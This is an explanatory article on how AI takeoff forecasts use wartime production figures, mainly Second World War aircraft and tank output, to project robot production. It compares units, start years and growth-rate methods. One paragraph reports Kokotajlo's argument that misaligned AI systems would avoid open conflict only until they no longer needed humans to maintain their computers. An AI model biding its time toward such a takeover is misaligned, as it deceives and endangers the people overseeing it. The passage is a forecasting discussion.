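# How AI takeoff forecasts use wartime production figures

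## What wartime production figures are used for in AI forecasts

During the Second World War, Ford built a bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, that produced about one aircraft an hour at its peak. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, the writer Scott Alexander used a wartime conversion like this to estimate how fast car factories could start making humanoid robots under superintelligent management. He reasoned that since the switch to bombers took about three years, the switch to robots might take one.

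Alexander did not name the plant, but "a bomber an hour" is Willow Run's famous figure. In several forecasts of what advanced AI would do to the economy, analysts take a number from the war, such as the growth of aircraft output, the time a car company needed to change products, or the share of national income spent on a weapons project, and use it to make projections about robots or AI hardware.

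AI takeoff forecasts use wartime production figures because the forecasts concern a demand shock, a sudden large rise in demand that makes producers expand faster, and good examples outside wartime are scarce. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026), at the research institute Epoch AI, looked for past cases in which a shock forced makers of complex goods to expand quickly. All six cases in their main comparison come from wars, four from the Second World War and two from the war in Ukraine.

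### Takeoff, and why factories matter to it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year, a definition that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) repeats. Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. The economy now doubles about every twenty years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows a fictional AI company from 2025 to superintelligence and beyond.

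Many takeoff forecasts begin with software. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI makes rapid progress by improving its own software on a roughly fixed amount of compute (the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems). This does not require building new factories.

AI forecasts use wartime production figures because software progress removes only some of the obstacles. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Smarter researchers can ease the compute shortage by getting more out of the same chips, but the factories still have to be built.

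How soon a robot economy could run without people matters if one worries about AI systems that do not share human goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that such systems would avoid open conflict for as long as they needed people to maintain their computers, so the danger changes once they no longer do. Kokotajlo thought that if an army of superintelligences appeared in early 2028, a robot economy of this kind would probably follow about a year later. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted the same premise for the sake of argument and guessed 2040.

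A similar gap separates the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra from the journalist Timothy B. Lee. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they debate when AI could run its own mines, chip plants, power stations and robots with no human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median is 50. Lee's estimate rests partly on his view that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. A wartime growth rate, if it applied, would shorten that interval but not the wait for the prototype itself, which Lee also expects to be long.

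The research organisation Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the physical counterpart of the intelligence explosion. Physical production would grow rapidly once robots and factories could build more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to expect this to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. Once developers have trained a powerful AI system, they can run millions of copies in parallel, but even with a perfect robot design, manufacturers would need years to build millions of robots. The speed of industrial growth also affects AI progress, because more industry means more energy and chips.

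### Growth rates, output and stock

Two measures of speed recur in this literature. The annual growth multiple is this year's output divided by last year's. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and one follows from the other:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth multiple)

Output is what producers make in a period, and stock is everything in use at one moment. Suppose a firm builds 10,000 robots in its first year and 25,000 in its second. Output has an annual growth multiple of 2.5, which gives a doubling time of about nine months. If no robots wear out, the stock at the end of the second year is 35,000, or 3.5 times what it was a year earlier. If output stays at 25,000 in the third year, the stock still rises by 71%, to 60,000.

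Annual output and total stock are easy to confuse. Wartime statistics usually record output, such as aircraft or tanks per year, while forecasts of compute often concern a stock of chips. Analysts measure that stock in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so that they can add up different kinds of chip. For example, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Analysts cannot directly apply a growth multiple for fighter plane production to a total of this kind.

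Not every wartime figure is a growth rate. A bomber an hour is a level of output, and three years is a duration. Alexander's argument depends only on the duration, not on how fast bomber production grew.

### Floor, central estimate or ceiling

A forecast can use a historical rate as a floor (the least to expect), a central estimate (the most likely value) or a ceiling (the most that is possible). This choice often affects the forecast more than the rate itself does.

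Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making roughly 200,000 humanoid robots a year by the end of 2027 on current trends. They also report that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the war. If robot output grew at that rate for three years, it would reach about 4.4 million a year at the end of 2030. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who think the idea is overblown can both cite the wartime figure, because it can be treated as a floor, a central estimate or a ceiling for robot growth. If it is a floor, robot output could quite possibly reach 10 million a year by the end of 2030. If it is a central estimate, 10 million would be surprising, since that is more than twice the most likely value. If it is a ceiling, output could not reach 10 million by then.

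There are reasonable arguments for treating wartime figures as either a floor or a ceiling on how fast robot production could grow. They could be a floor because robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might create a far larger demand shock than any war did, and AI managers might avoid mistakes that human ones made. Alexander described the bomber conversion as "kind of a comedy of errors", even though it was the fastest on record. The figures could be a ceiling because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, a power that no robot company has. Denain and Rivière make the points about demand and government authority, and conclude that it is unclear whether the cases they studied are optimistic or pessimistic for robotics.

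They also assume ordinary human engineers and managers, and mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. A reader who expects superintelligent management therefore has a reason to treat their range as a lower bound. That reason seems inconclusive if the range already overstates what firms can do without wartime powers, because better management might then only make up the difference.

All three roles appear in the LessWrong comments on Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which estimated that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. One commenter considered the war the right comparison for an expansion run by humans, and guessed at tenfold growth a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. A reply used the war to check whether that guess was too high, saying that tenfold growth for five years running "sounds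 like a lot" and that wartime producers did not quite manage it. A later comment argued that human precedents such as the wartime scale-up should be the lower bound, even after a roughly fivefold adjustment for superintelligence.

The arithmetic supports the reply. The first commenter recalled that combat aircraft output grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. At those rates, robot output that started at 10,000 would reach 1.6 million a year after one tenfold year and four doublings, which is several hundred times short of a billion.

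A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate a new one. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* warns that comparisons between industry and fast-breeding organisms are "prone to reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other with a different set of cases. Disputes over wartime figures can continue even when both sides agree on which case to use.

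### Who borrows which figure

Few of these authors say what they use the production figures for, so readers have to infer it from the argument. Here, factory conversion means switching plants, workers and suppliers from one product to another, and a speed-up factor is the number by which a forecaster divides a historical duration to allow for help from advanced AI.

| Forecast | Quantity borrowed | Thing projected | Role |
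|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | How much demand shocks raised annual growth multiples (1.4 to 2.2 times) | Yearly robot output at the end of 2030 | Central estimate for a human-run expansion, with its bias left open |
| Berg and Ho | Peak share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project (0.4%) and Apollo (0.8%) | Compute for one very large training run by the end of 2027 | Central estimate, on condition that such a project happens |
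| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Speed of wartime factory conversion (about three years in Alexander's account) | Time to reach a million new robots a month | Floor on speed; central estimate after a speed-up factor |
| Todd | Time car companies took to switch to planes and tanks ("a matter of years") | Time to reach about a billion robots a year | Central estimate without AI help; floor with it |
| Forethought | None from wartime | Initial doubling time of the robot stock | No wartime figure to place |

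The speed-up factors are acknowledged guesses. Alexander spoke of going three times faster than the bomber conversions, the appendix to *AI 2027* gives "about 5x faster", and Todd allows anything from 2 to 10. The spending comparison draws only partly on wartime figures, since Berg and Ho base their main calculation on the Apollo share, which comes from a peacetime programme.

Forethought's note reaches a fast rate by a different method. It compares the value factories produce in a year with the value of their equipment, and a robot's likely earnings with its cost, and estimates an initial doubling time on the order of a year. The historical precedents it mentions are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also gets a doubling roughly every year, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

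Wartime figures can also enter forecasts indirectly. In the second part of the technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder checks the modelled growth of the robot population against Epoch's projections, including doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot. Those doubling times come from the demand-shock cases, most of them from the Second World War. The agreement gives some support to the model, but citing Binder as support for the wartime range would count part of the same evidence twice.

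Published models rarely, if ever, use wartime production rates to cap compute growth. Analysts who expect compute growth to slow tend to look at the chip and data-centre industry itself. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, for instance, adds a year of lead time for each further tenfold increase in the compute stock. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compares the growth of training compute with historical rates for mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing rather than wartime production. Berg and Ho come closest to a wartime projection of compute, but they base it on a budget and use no production rate from the 1940s.

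An analyst makes a series of choices to turn a wartime record into a forecast, and a mistake in an early choice affects every later step. The first choice is which record to use. In Denain and Rivière's figures, Soviet tank output grew less than twofold a year during the war, while American synthetic rubber output grew more than fourfold. The analyst then converts the surge into a growth rate and estimates how much of it came from existing plants, because the world can convert its car factories only once. Anyone who expects AI to run the expansion must also pick a speed-up factor. A forecast based on wartime spending instead has to convert a share of GDP into chips, and a rate that suited aircraft may not suit semiconductor plants. Finally, the analyst can compare the result with estimates from costs and inputs, and repeat the calculation under other interpretations of the history.

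## Choosing which wartime production record to use

The usual figures for American military aircraft production in the Second World War are accurate. Output rose from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, a 16-fold increase in four years. *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1945* (1945), a handbook from the manufacturers' trade body, the Aircraft Industries Association, gives 6,086 planes for 1940 and 96,369 for 1944. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics that also covers experimental planes and Canadian production financed by the United States, gives 6,028 and 95,272. In both records, output grew by an average factor of 2.0 a year.

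But the same factories in the same war also yield rates of 1.1, 1.7, 2.6 and 3.2, and all of these are correct too.

| Year | Military aircraft | Multiple of previous year | Airframe weight with spares (million pounds) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | 1.2 | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 24.6 | – |
| 1941 | 19,290 | 3.2 | 85.7 | 3.5 |
| 1942 | 47,873 | 2.5 | 292.6 | 3.4 |
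| 1943 | 85,946 | 1.8 | 742.9 | 2.5 |
| 1944 | 96,369 | 1.1 | 1,110.7 | 1.5 |
| Average, 1940–44 | | 2.0 | | 2.6 |

The multiples are calculated from the Aircraft Industries Association's output figures. They average 2.8 from 1940 to 1942 and 1.7 from 1941 to 1944.

Monthly output peaked at 9,117 planes in March 1944 and fell to 6,697 in December, 24% fewer than in December 1943. The annual total still rose by 12% in 1944, but only because output had been so much lower in early 1943.

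The military had begun to need fewer planes, so this plateau doesn't show the most that American factories could make. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of the aircraft plants, quotes a War Production Board report according to which each quarterly aircraft schedule in 1944 was a cut from the one before, partly because combat losses were lower than expected. Demand for robots might not run out so soon, so someone forecasting robot production has a reason to end the window in 1943, which gives a multiple of 2.4 a year. But the annual multiples were already shrinking before the cuts, from 3.2 in 1941 to 1.8 in 1943, so it would also be wrong to carry the early rate forward.

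### Counting planes or weighing them

The total weight of airframes (the planes' bodies, wings and tails) grew 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, or by an average factor of 2.6 a year. That is a doubling time of just under nine months, compared with twelve months for the number of planes.

The difference arises because the planes got bigger. In the *Aircraft and Equipment* figures, trainers fell from 45% of output in 1940 to 8% in 1944, while heavy bomber output rose from 61 planes to 15,173. In *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Levenson (1944) found that the average plane, with its spare parts, weighed about 4,500 pounds in 1941 and 12,150 pounds in June 1944.

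*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, gives two more measures. Over the same four years, total engine horsepower grew about 27-fold and the money value of output about 30-fold, so both grew by an average factor of roughly 2.3 a year. The money figure is the least reliable of all the measures because it values 1940 output at that year's costs but 1944 output at a fixed set of unit costs.

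Robot forecasts usually count robots, but plane counts understate how much the factories expanded, because the average plane took much more work to build in 1944 than in 1940. If future robots stay about the same size, the total weight of planes built is probably the better guide to how fast the work grew. Another option is to count a single type of plane, which removes most of the effect of the changing mix. Fighter output grew 2.2-fold a year from 1940 to 1944. Denain and Rivière report 2.8-fold for American fighters, which must rest on an earlier start date or a different count, because the highest growth in any single year in the Army Air Forces figures is 2.6-fold, in 1941.

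### Small bases, idle workers and early orders

A small starting figure makes it easy to get a large growth multiple, and American factories made only 51 military aircraft in October 1939. From 2,141 planes in 1939, output grew 45-fold in five years, or 2.1-fold a year. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives only 921 warplanes for 1939, presumably on a narrower definition, which makes the increase 105-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The two sources agree on 1944 to within a hundred planes, so the difference in growth rates comes from their 1939 figures.

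The First World War is a more extreme case. By the Aircraft Industries Association's figures, American deliveries and exports rose from 411 planes in 1916 to 14,020 in 1918, which is 5.8-fold growth a year. The Association warns that figures from before 1925 are good only as indications of trend. Even if they were exact, the higher growth rate would not be good evidence that American industry was better at expanding in 1917 than in 1942. In the Second World War, the largest absolute increase came in 1943, when output rose 1.8-fold, or by about 38,000 planes. The 3.2-fold increase in 1941 added about 13,000.

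A small industry can also draw resources from the much larger economy around it. The Association estimated that aircraft plants and equipment made up 0.3% of the value of American manufacturing facilities in 1939 and 6.1% at the end of 1944. Another increase by the same factor would have put the share above 100%. A robot industry might start similarly small, but a forecaster who extends a wartime growth rate over several years should check when the industry would no longer be small.

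Some of the early growth also used workers and plant that the Depression had left idle. It is hard to say how much, because this slack was disappearing as the build-up began. Ilzetzki reports that the economy was close to full employment by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The economic historian Alexander Field writes in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that barely 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before Pearl Harbor, and that factories had completed only one in twelve of the aircraft by then.

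These two claims are compatible. If both are right, American factories built most of the planes after the idle workers had largely run out. From 1941 to 1944, output grew 1.7-fold a year by number of planes and 2.3-fold by weight, and those rates are safer to use for an economy without much slack. Even so, the plants found more workers. According to Levenson, the number of women making airframes, engines and propellers rose from 23,000 in January 1942 to almost 500,000 later in the war.

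Productivity growth before the war matters, as well as low unemployment, when comparing 1941 with today. Field (2026) argues in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that productivity improved so much in the 1930s that the US economy's potential output was far higher in 1941 than in 1929. The US therefore had more unused potential when it mobilised than its 1929 output would suggest.

Counting from Pearl Harbor creates a different problem, because preparation had begun well over a year earlier. Britain and France had ordered American planes and helped pay for plants. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. By the end of 1941 purchasers had awarded about $10 billion in aircraft contracts, a sixth of the total awarded through March 1945. Some items had production cycles as long as two years, so part of the surge of 1942 and 1943 resulted from decisions made in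 1940 and 1941. For robots, the equivalent start date would be when firms begin ordering plants and tools in bulk. A forecast that applies the wartime rate from the day a capable robot appears leaves out the preparation period.

### Failures and slower countries

People tend to look up production surges they have already heard of, which are mostly the successful ones. The plant-by-plant figures in *Aircraft and Equipment* also include failures. Output at Brewster's Pennsylvania plant fell from 311 planes in 1941 to 188 in 1942. Higgins, in New Orleans, completed two transport planes in the whole war, and Fisher Body, in Cleveland, completed 14 fighters. Someone who looked only at Ford's Willow Run would find almost 13-fold growth a year, from 24 bombers in 1942 to 3,991 in 1944.

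National totals are safer to use than the record of any one factory because they include the bad plants as well as the good ones. But the American aircraft programme is also a selected case. It was the largest item in the military budget, and analysts cannot use cases they chose because output rose sharply to estimate how often a demand shock produces such a rise.

British aircraft output grew 1.2-fold a year from 1940 to 1943, while American output grew 2.4-fold a year. Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, told the UK Parliament that Britain produced 15,049 aircraft in 1940 and 26,263 in 1943.

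Much of the gap comes from timing. British expansion began with the rearmament programmes of the later 1930s, which Ritchie describes in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, and was well advanced by 1940. British output rose 2.8-fold in 1939 alone. Comparing the two countries from a similar starting output removes only some of the difference. Britain made 2,827 planes in 1938 and 9.3 times as many five years later, while the United States made 2,141 in 1939 and 45 times as many five years later.

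Cripps also warned that the types of aircraft had changed from year to year, so the totals gave an incomplete picture of productive effort. The shift in mix that held down the American count probably held down the British one too. A reply in anetos05's forum thread *Why did British aircraft production stagnate a bit during the war?* cites official statistics in which output of trainers and miscellaneous types fell from 5,932 in 1942 to 2,877 in 1944, while output of heavy bombers rose.

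### Did the factories become more productive?

An industry can grow by adding workers and machines or by getting more out of the ones it has. In Levenson's figures, the number of people making airframes, including those at subcontractors, rose 6.6-fold between January 1941 and May 1944. Output per worker rose 4.6-fold measured by the weight of the planes, but only 1.3-fold measured by their number. The choice of unit therefore determines whether one finds a large gain in productivity or growth that came mostly from hiring.

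Economists have often attributed wartime productivity gains to learning by doing, meaning that producers become more efficient as they gain experience. Individual planes did become much quicker to build. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later, according to *The Production Record*. If experience alone caused these gains, a forecaster can assume that making more robots will by itself make robots cheaper and faster to produce.

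The government gave more orders to plants that it expected to fill them. Ilzetzki found that production lines with more cumulative output by May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. Some of the apparent learning may therefore reflect orders going to plants that were already more productive.

Ilzetzki needed changes in demand that were unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing. The data came from monthly reports by 61 plants making 83 models of aircraft. For each production line, Ilzetzki predicted demand from the output of the same broad type of plane, such as fighters or bombers, at all the other plants. Strategy largely determined whether the military wanted more fighters or more bombers, so a rise in fighter output elsewhere is unlikely to reflect the efficiency of one fighter line.

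On this method, a 1% increase in demand raised total factor productivity (how many planes a line made from a given amount of labour and floor space) by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was about twice as large in plants that were already using their capital heavily early in the war. Ilzetzki, whose study the *American Economic Review* published in 2024, calls this "learning by necessity". Plants that were short of room and workers reorganised production, contracted work out and fought absenteeism because they had no easier way to fill their orders.

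This result supports forecasts of a robot boom in an economy near full employment, since tight capacity seems to have spurred improvement. But if the estimate held for very large changes, which the study does not establish, a tenfold increase in output would come with only roughly a doubling of productivity, so factories would still need nearly five times the labour and floor space. The study also excludes production lines that made fewer than 100 planes or ran for less than six months, such as those at Higgins and Fisher Body.

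Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the war, are another classic example of learning by doing. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) added archival records of the yards' investment and the ships' quality to the evidence. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the investment data, and part of the rise in productivity came from building lower-quality ships. Thompson's 1997 draft measured quality at one large yard, Calship, by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger the crew.

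A forecaster who uses the Liberty ship learning curve may therefore credit experience with gains that came from new equipment, and then leave the equipment out of the forecast. The fractures are another reason to be careful with unit counts, which count a ship that cracked the same as one that didn't.

Field (2023) goes further than Thompson and argues that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell during the war. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, after growing by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. Field attributes the decline mainly to the sudden switch to products that factories had little experience of making. Shortages, hoarding of materials and interrupted production made the decline worse from 1942.

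Field uses an example to explain how this can be true even though every plane was getting quicker to build. A country makes B-24s for a while, stops to replace its specialised tools, and then makes B-29s. Costs fall throughout each production run, so an observer at almost any moment sees productivity rising. But the B-29 starts out far more expensive than the B-24 was, and on average it cost about three times as much. Whether productivity rose over the whole period depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth, and there is no ordinary market price for comparing them because only governments bought bombers.

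Field's own estimate is open to challenge for the same reason. Field adjusts manufacturing output for inflation with consumer price indexes, although roughly 40% of manufacturing in 1944 was munitions. If munitions prices rose less than consumer prices, real output was higher than Field calculates, and productivity fell less or not at all. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced, but Field replies that the alternatives may be worse, since Commerce Department economists during the war assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field also puts more weight on comparing 1941 with 1948, because factories were mostly making civilian goods in both years. That comparison seems solid enough to show that the war did not lastingly raise manufacturing productivity, but the yearly estimates for the war itself are much less certain.

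Ilzetzki and Field could both be right. Ilzetzki follows one model on one production line, so disruption from changing products barely affects the results, whereas Field's totals include it. Levenson's figures show slight signs of both effects. Airframe weight per worker doubled between early 1941 and the summer of 1942, stalled until the following spring as a new phase of the production programme began, and then almost doubled again within a year.

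For robots, the choice may depend largely on how often designs change. If manufacturers keep one design for years, the improvement within a wartime production run is a fair guide. If they replace the design every year, each switch will disrupt production, and a rate from a mature production line will be too high. Field's result also means that output of one favoured product can rise rapidly while manufacturing as a whole becomes less efficient. A growth rate for aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how fast an entire industrial economy could grow.

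### What to state with a wartime rate

Anyone who quotes a wartime growth rate should give the product, unit, country, start year and end year. A reader can check "US military aircraft, by number, 1940 to 1944: 2.0 a year", but not "Wartime production doubled every year", which gives none of these details. The table starts with the US aircraft figure and changes one detail at a time, except that the British figures also end a year earlier, in 1943.

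| Element changed | New value | Annual growth multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | US military aircraft, by number, 1940–44 | 2.0 |
| Product | Heavy bombers only | 4.0 |
| Product | Trainers only | 1.3 |
| Unit | Airframe weight | 2.6 |
| Start year | 1941 | 1.7 |
| End year | 1942 | 2.8 |
| Country | Britain, 1940–43 | 1.2 (United States over the same years: 2.4) |

The gaps between these growth rates compound quickly in a forecast. After three years of growing 2.6-fold a year, as airframe weight did, yearly output would be about 3.5 times as high as after three years of growing 1.7-fold a year, as the number of planes did from 1941.

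## Turning a wartime surge into a growth rate

Denain and Rivière measure how much a demand shock changed the growth rate of production, then apply that change to the current growth rates of robot production. Applying the wartime growth rate of fighter planes directly to robots would ignore their different starting growth rates. American fighter output was growing by about 25% a year before the wartime surge, while world output of four-legged robots has more than doubled each year, on average, since 2022.

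The forecasters estimate how fast robot makers could expand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that a robot costing a fraction of a human worker would face nearly unlimited demand, and that money would essentially stop being a constraint. They start from estimates of how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

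| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time (months) | Annual growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 | 1.29 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 | 1.22 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 | 1.09 |

The multiples in the last column follow from the doubling times.

Humanoids are the hardest to project. Output is tiny, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can do little useful work today. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 16 million a year in 2030 even without a demand shock. Denain and Rivière think the current pace is probably anomalous and assume the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be roughly 200,000 a year.

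It is unclear from later news whether that slowdown is coming. The Chinese firm AGIBOT completed its 15,000th robot in June 2026, as Jungco reported in *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* (2026). That total is cumulative and may include robots that are not humanoids, but it is still large compared with the 16,000 humanoids produced worldwide in 2025. Tesla has moved more slowly. In July 2026 it was still installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), and Elon Musk told analysts that Optimus would be the hardest Tesla product yet to scale up.

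### Multiplying by the change

For each of six historical cases, Denain and Rivière give the annual growth multiple before and after the shock. Dividing the later multiple by the earlier one shows how much growth sped up.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
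| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

FPV ("first-person view") drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera feed.

From what they call the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2. Soviet tanks set the bottom of the range and American fighters set the top. They then calculate:

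new annual multiple = current annual multiple × (multiple after the shock ÷ multiple before it)

Quadruped output now grows 2.30-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold annual growth, a doubling time of about seven months. Multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1-fold growth, a doubling time of about five months. The published range is slightly wider, at five to eight months.

The published range for drones, wheeled robots and arms is 10 to 16 months. The same calculation gives 8 to 14 months for drones, 8 to 16 for wheeled robots and 10 to 20 for arms. The differences are small, but they matter to anyone who quotes the published range as a benchmark, as Binder did.

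To turn these rates into numbers of robots, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock arrives at the end of 2027 and that the faster growth lasts three years. Humanoid output would be growing about 2.5-fold a year by then, so the shock would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of this growth would take annual output from 200,000 to between 9 and 34 million, which they give as roughly 10 to 30 million. Quadrupeds, starting from about 500,000, would reach 15 to 60 million. They give 150 to 600 million for drones and wheeled robots.

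The humanoid figure depends heavily on the assumed slowdown. If humanoid output instead kept doubling every six months until the shock, and the shock then multiplied that faster growth rate, output would reach 45 to 175 million a year by the end of 2030.

This method also requires two growth rates from each historical case, so a forecaster has to choose two sets of dates. Using the Army Air Forces' figure of 2.2-fold growth for fighters instead of 2.8-fold, with the same pre-war rate, lowers the fighter ratio from 2.24 to 1.76 and the top of the humanoid range from 34 million to about 17 million.

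Pre-war rates can be even less stable, because peacetime armies bought so little. American factories built 150 tanks in 1937, 18 in 1939 and 365 in 1940. The annual multiple before the surge is therefore 1.3 if the count starts in 1937 and 20 if it starts in 1939. Using 1.3 instead of 2.57 would raise the ratio for American tanks to more than 3, well above the range of 1.4 to 2.2.

Denain and Rivière also say that producers can sustain the faster rates for years while demand lasts. The tank figures support this only as an average over three years. Output rose 11-fold in 1941, 6.6-fold in 1942 and 1.4-fold in 1943, then fell by almost half in 1944. The average is fine for projecting the first three years of a boom, but the tank figures don't support extending it to a fourth or fifth year.

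### Whether to leave out rubber and drones

The range leaves out the largest ratio, synthetic rubber at 4.65, and the smallest, FPV drones at 1.19. The median ratio is 1.72 with or without them, but omitting them makes the range much narrower. With all six cases, the same calculation gives anywhere from 5 million to more than 300 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030.

Leaving out rubber makes sense because American firms and the government built that industry from almost nothing, which Denain and Rivière point out took four years even with massive public funding. A new industry's growth ratio is a poor guide to the growth of drones or vacuum cleaners, which factories already make by the million. It would be odd to apply the ratio to humanoids either, even though they are arguably also close to the start, because Denain and Rivière have already treated the humanoids' early growth as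 anomalous and slowed it down.

Leaving out FPV drones is harder to defend, because the case is recent and is the only one of the six in which the product is itself a robot on the paper's list.

The argument for excluding the world total is that it may hide what happened in the country at war. Denain and Rivière note that wartime FPV drone production began in artisan workshops, without ordinary factories, and grew to more than 2 million a year. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, puts Ukraine's 2025 output at around 4 million drones and robotic systems of all kinds. To reach that level, Ukrainian output must have grown far more than 1.32-fold a year.

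However, some of that national growth replaced imports. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Chris Miller describes a boom in new Ukrainian firms that first sourced drones and later produced them. A firm that switches from buying drones abroad to making them at home raises national output but may not raise world output. Since the forecast is about world robot production, the world figure is probably the right one, and the low end of the range should be nearer 1.2 than 1.4. That would lower the bottom of the humanoid range from about 9 million to about 5 million.

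The notes that accompany the main report also cover satellites, GLP-1 drugs (the class that includes weight-loss medicines) and demand shocks from the Covid pandemic. Denain and Rivière regard these as more distant comparisons. They are more distant as products, but the boom in weight-loss drugs is closer than tank production to a commercial robot boom in one way, because the drug makers were responding to customers and had no government that could order other firms to help.

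### Three ways to carry over an acceleration

Multiplying by the ratio is only one way to read the table of six cases. A forecaster could also copy the wartime multiple and use it as the new growth rate for robots, whatever the old one was. Or the forecaster could speed up current growth, which means scaling the logarithm of the annual multiple:

ln(new multiple) = ln(current multiple) × ln(multiple after the shock) ÷ ln(multiple before it)

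This amounts to dividing the doubling time by a fixed number, which is 4.6 for American fighters and 1.6 for American tanks.

Drones now double every 33 months. The table shows how many months doubling would take under each method after a shock like each of the six.

| Case | Multiply by the ratio | Copy the wartime multiple | Speed up current growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber | 5 | 5 | undefined |
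| US fighter planes | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| US tanks | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| Artillery shells | 11 | 16 | undefined |
| Soviet tanks | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| World FPV drones | 20 | 30 | 12 |

On current trends, drone output would be about 26 million a year in 2027. Based on only the four cases inside the 1.4 to 2.2 range, three years of faster growth would raise annual output to between 170 and 630 million under the multiplying method, and to between 130 million and 2.4 billion under the copying method. The speeding-up method gives 90 to 870 million, based on three of those cases because it excludes shells.

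The methods differ because they rest on different ideas of why growth accelerates.

Multiplying treats the shock as an addition to existing growth. A factor of 1.4 adds about half a doubling a year and a factor of 2.2 adds slightly more than one, however fast output was already growing. This makes sense if the old causes of growth, such as falling prices, continue while new money pays for additional factories, but less sense if both draw on the same resources. For example, a robot maker that is already opening plants as fast as it can get the machinery may not be able to add another doubling a year.

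Copying a wartime multiple assumes that once demand is effectively unlimited, the pace depends only on how quickly people can build plants, train workers and organise suppliers, so the product's peacetime production trend is irrelevant. From the same row of the table, copying the fighter multiple gives 4.4 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, while multiplying by the fighter ratio gives about 36 million.

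Treating the surge as a speed-up assumes that the shock makes the existing process run faster, as if fighter makers had fitted 4.6 years of peacetime growth into each year of war. That might describe an industry held back by steps that more funding can shorten, such as testing designs and setting up pilot lines. It cannot describe an industry that was not growing, because speeding up zero growth still gives zero. When prewar growth was close to zero, the estimated speed-up is very large and sensitive to the exact rate. If American synthetic rubber output had grown by 1% a year before the war, the speed-up would be about 150-fold, and at 2% a year it would be about 80-fold.

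Copying and speeding up both give implausible results for quadrupeds. Copying the Soviet tank multiple would mean that a huge rise in demand slowed quadruped growth from its current 2.3 to 1.91. Speeding up quadruped growth by the fighter factor would mean 46-fold growth every year. Multiplying at least avoids results like these, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

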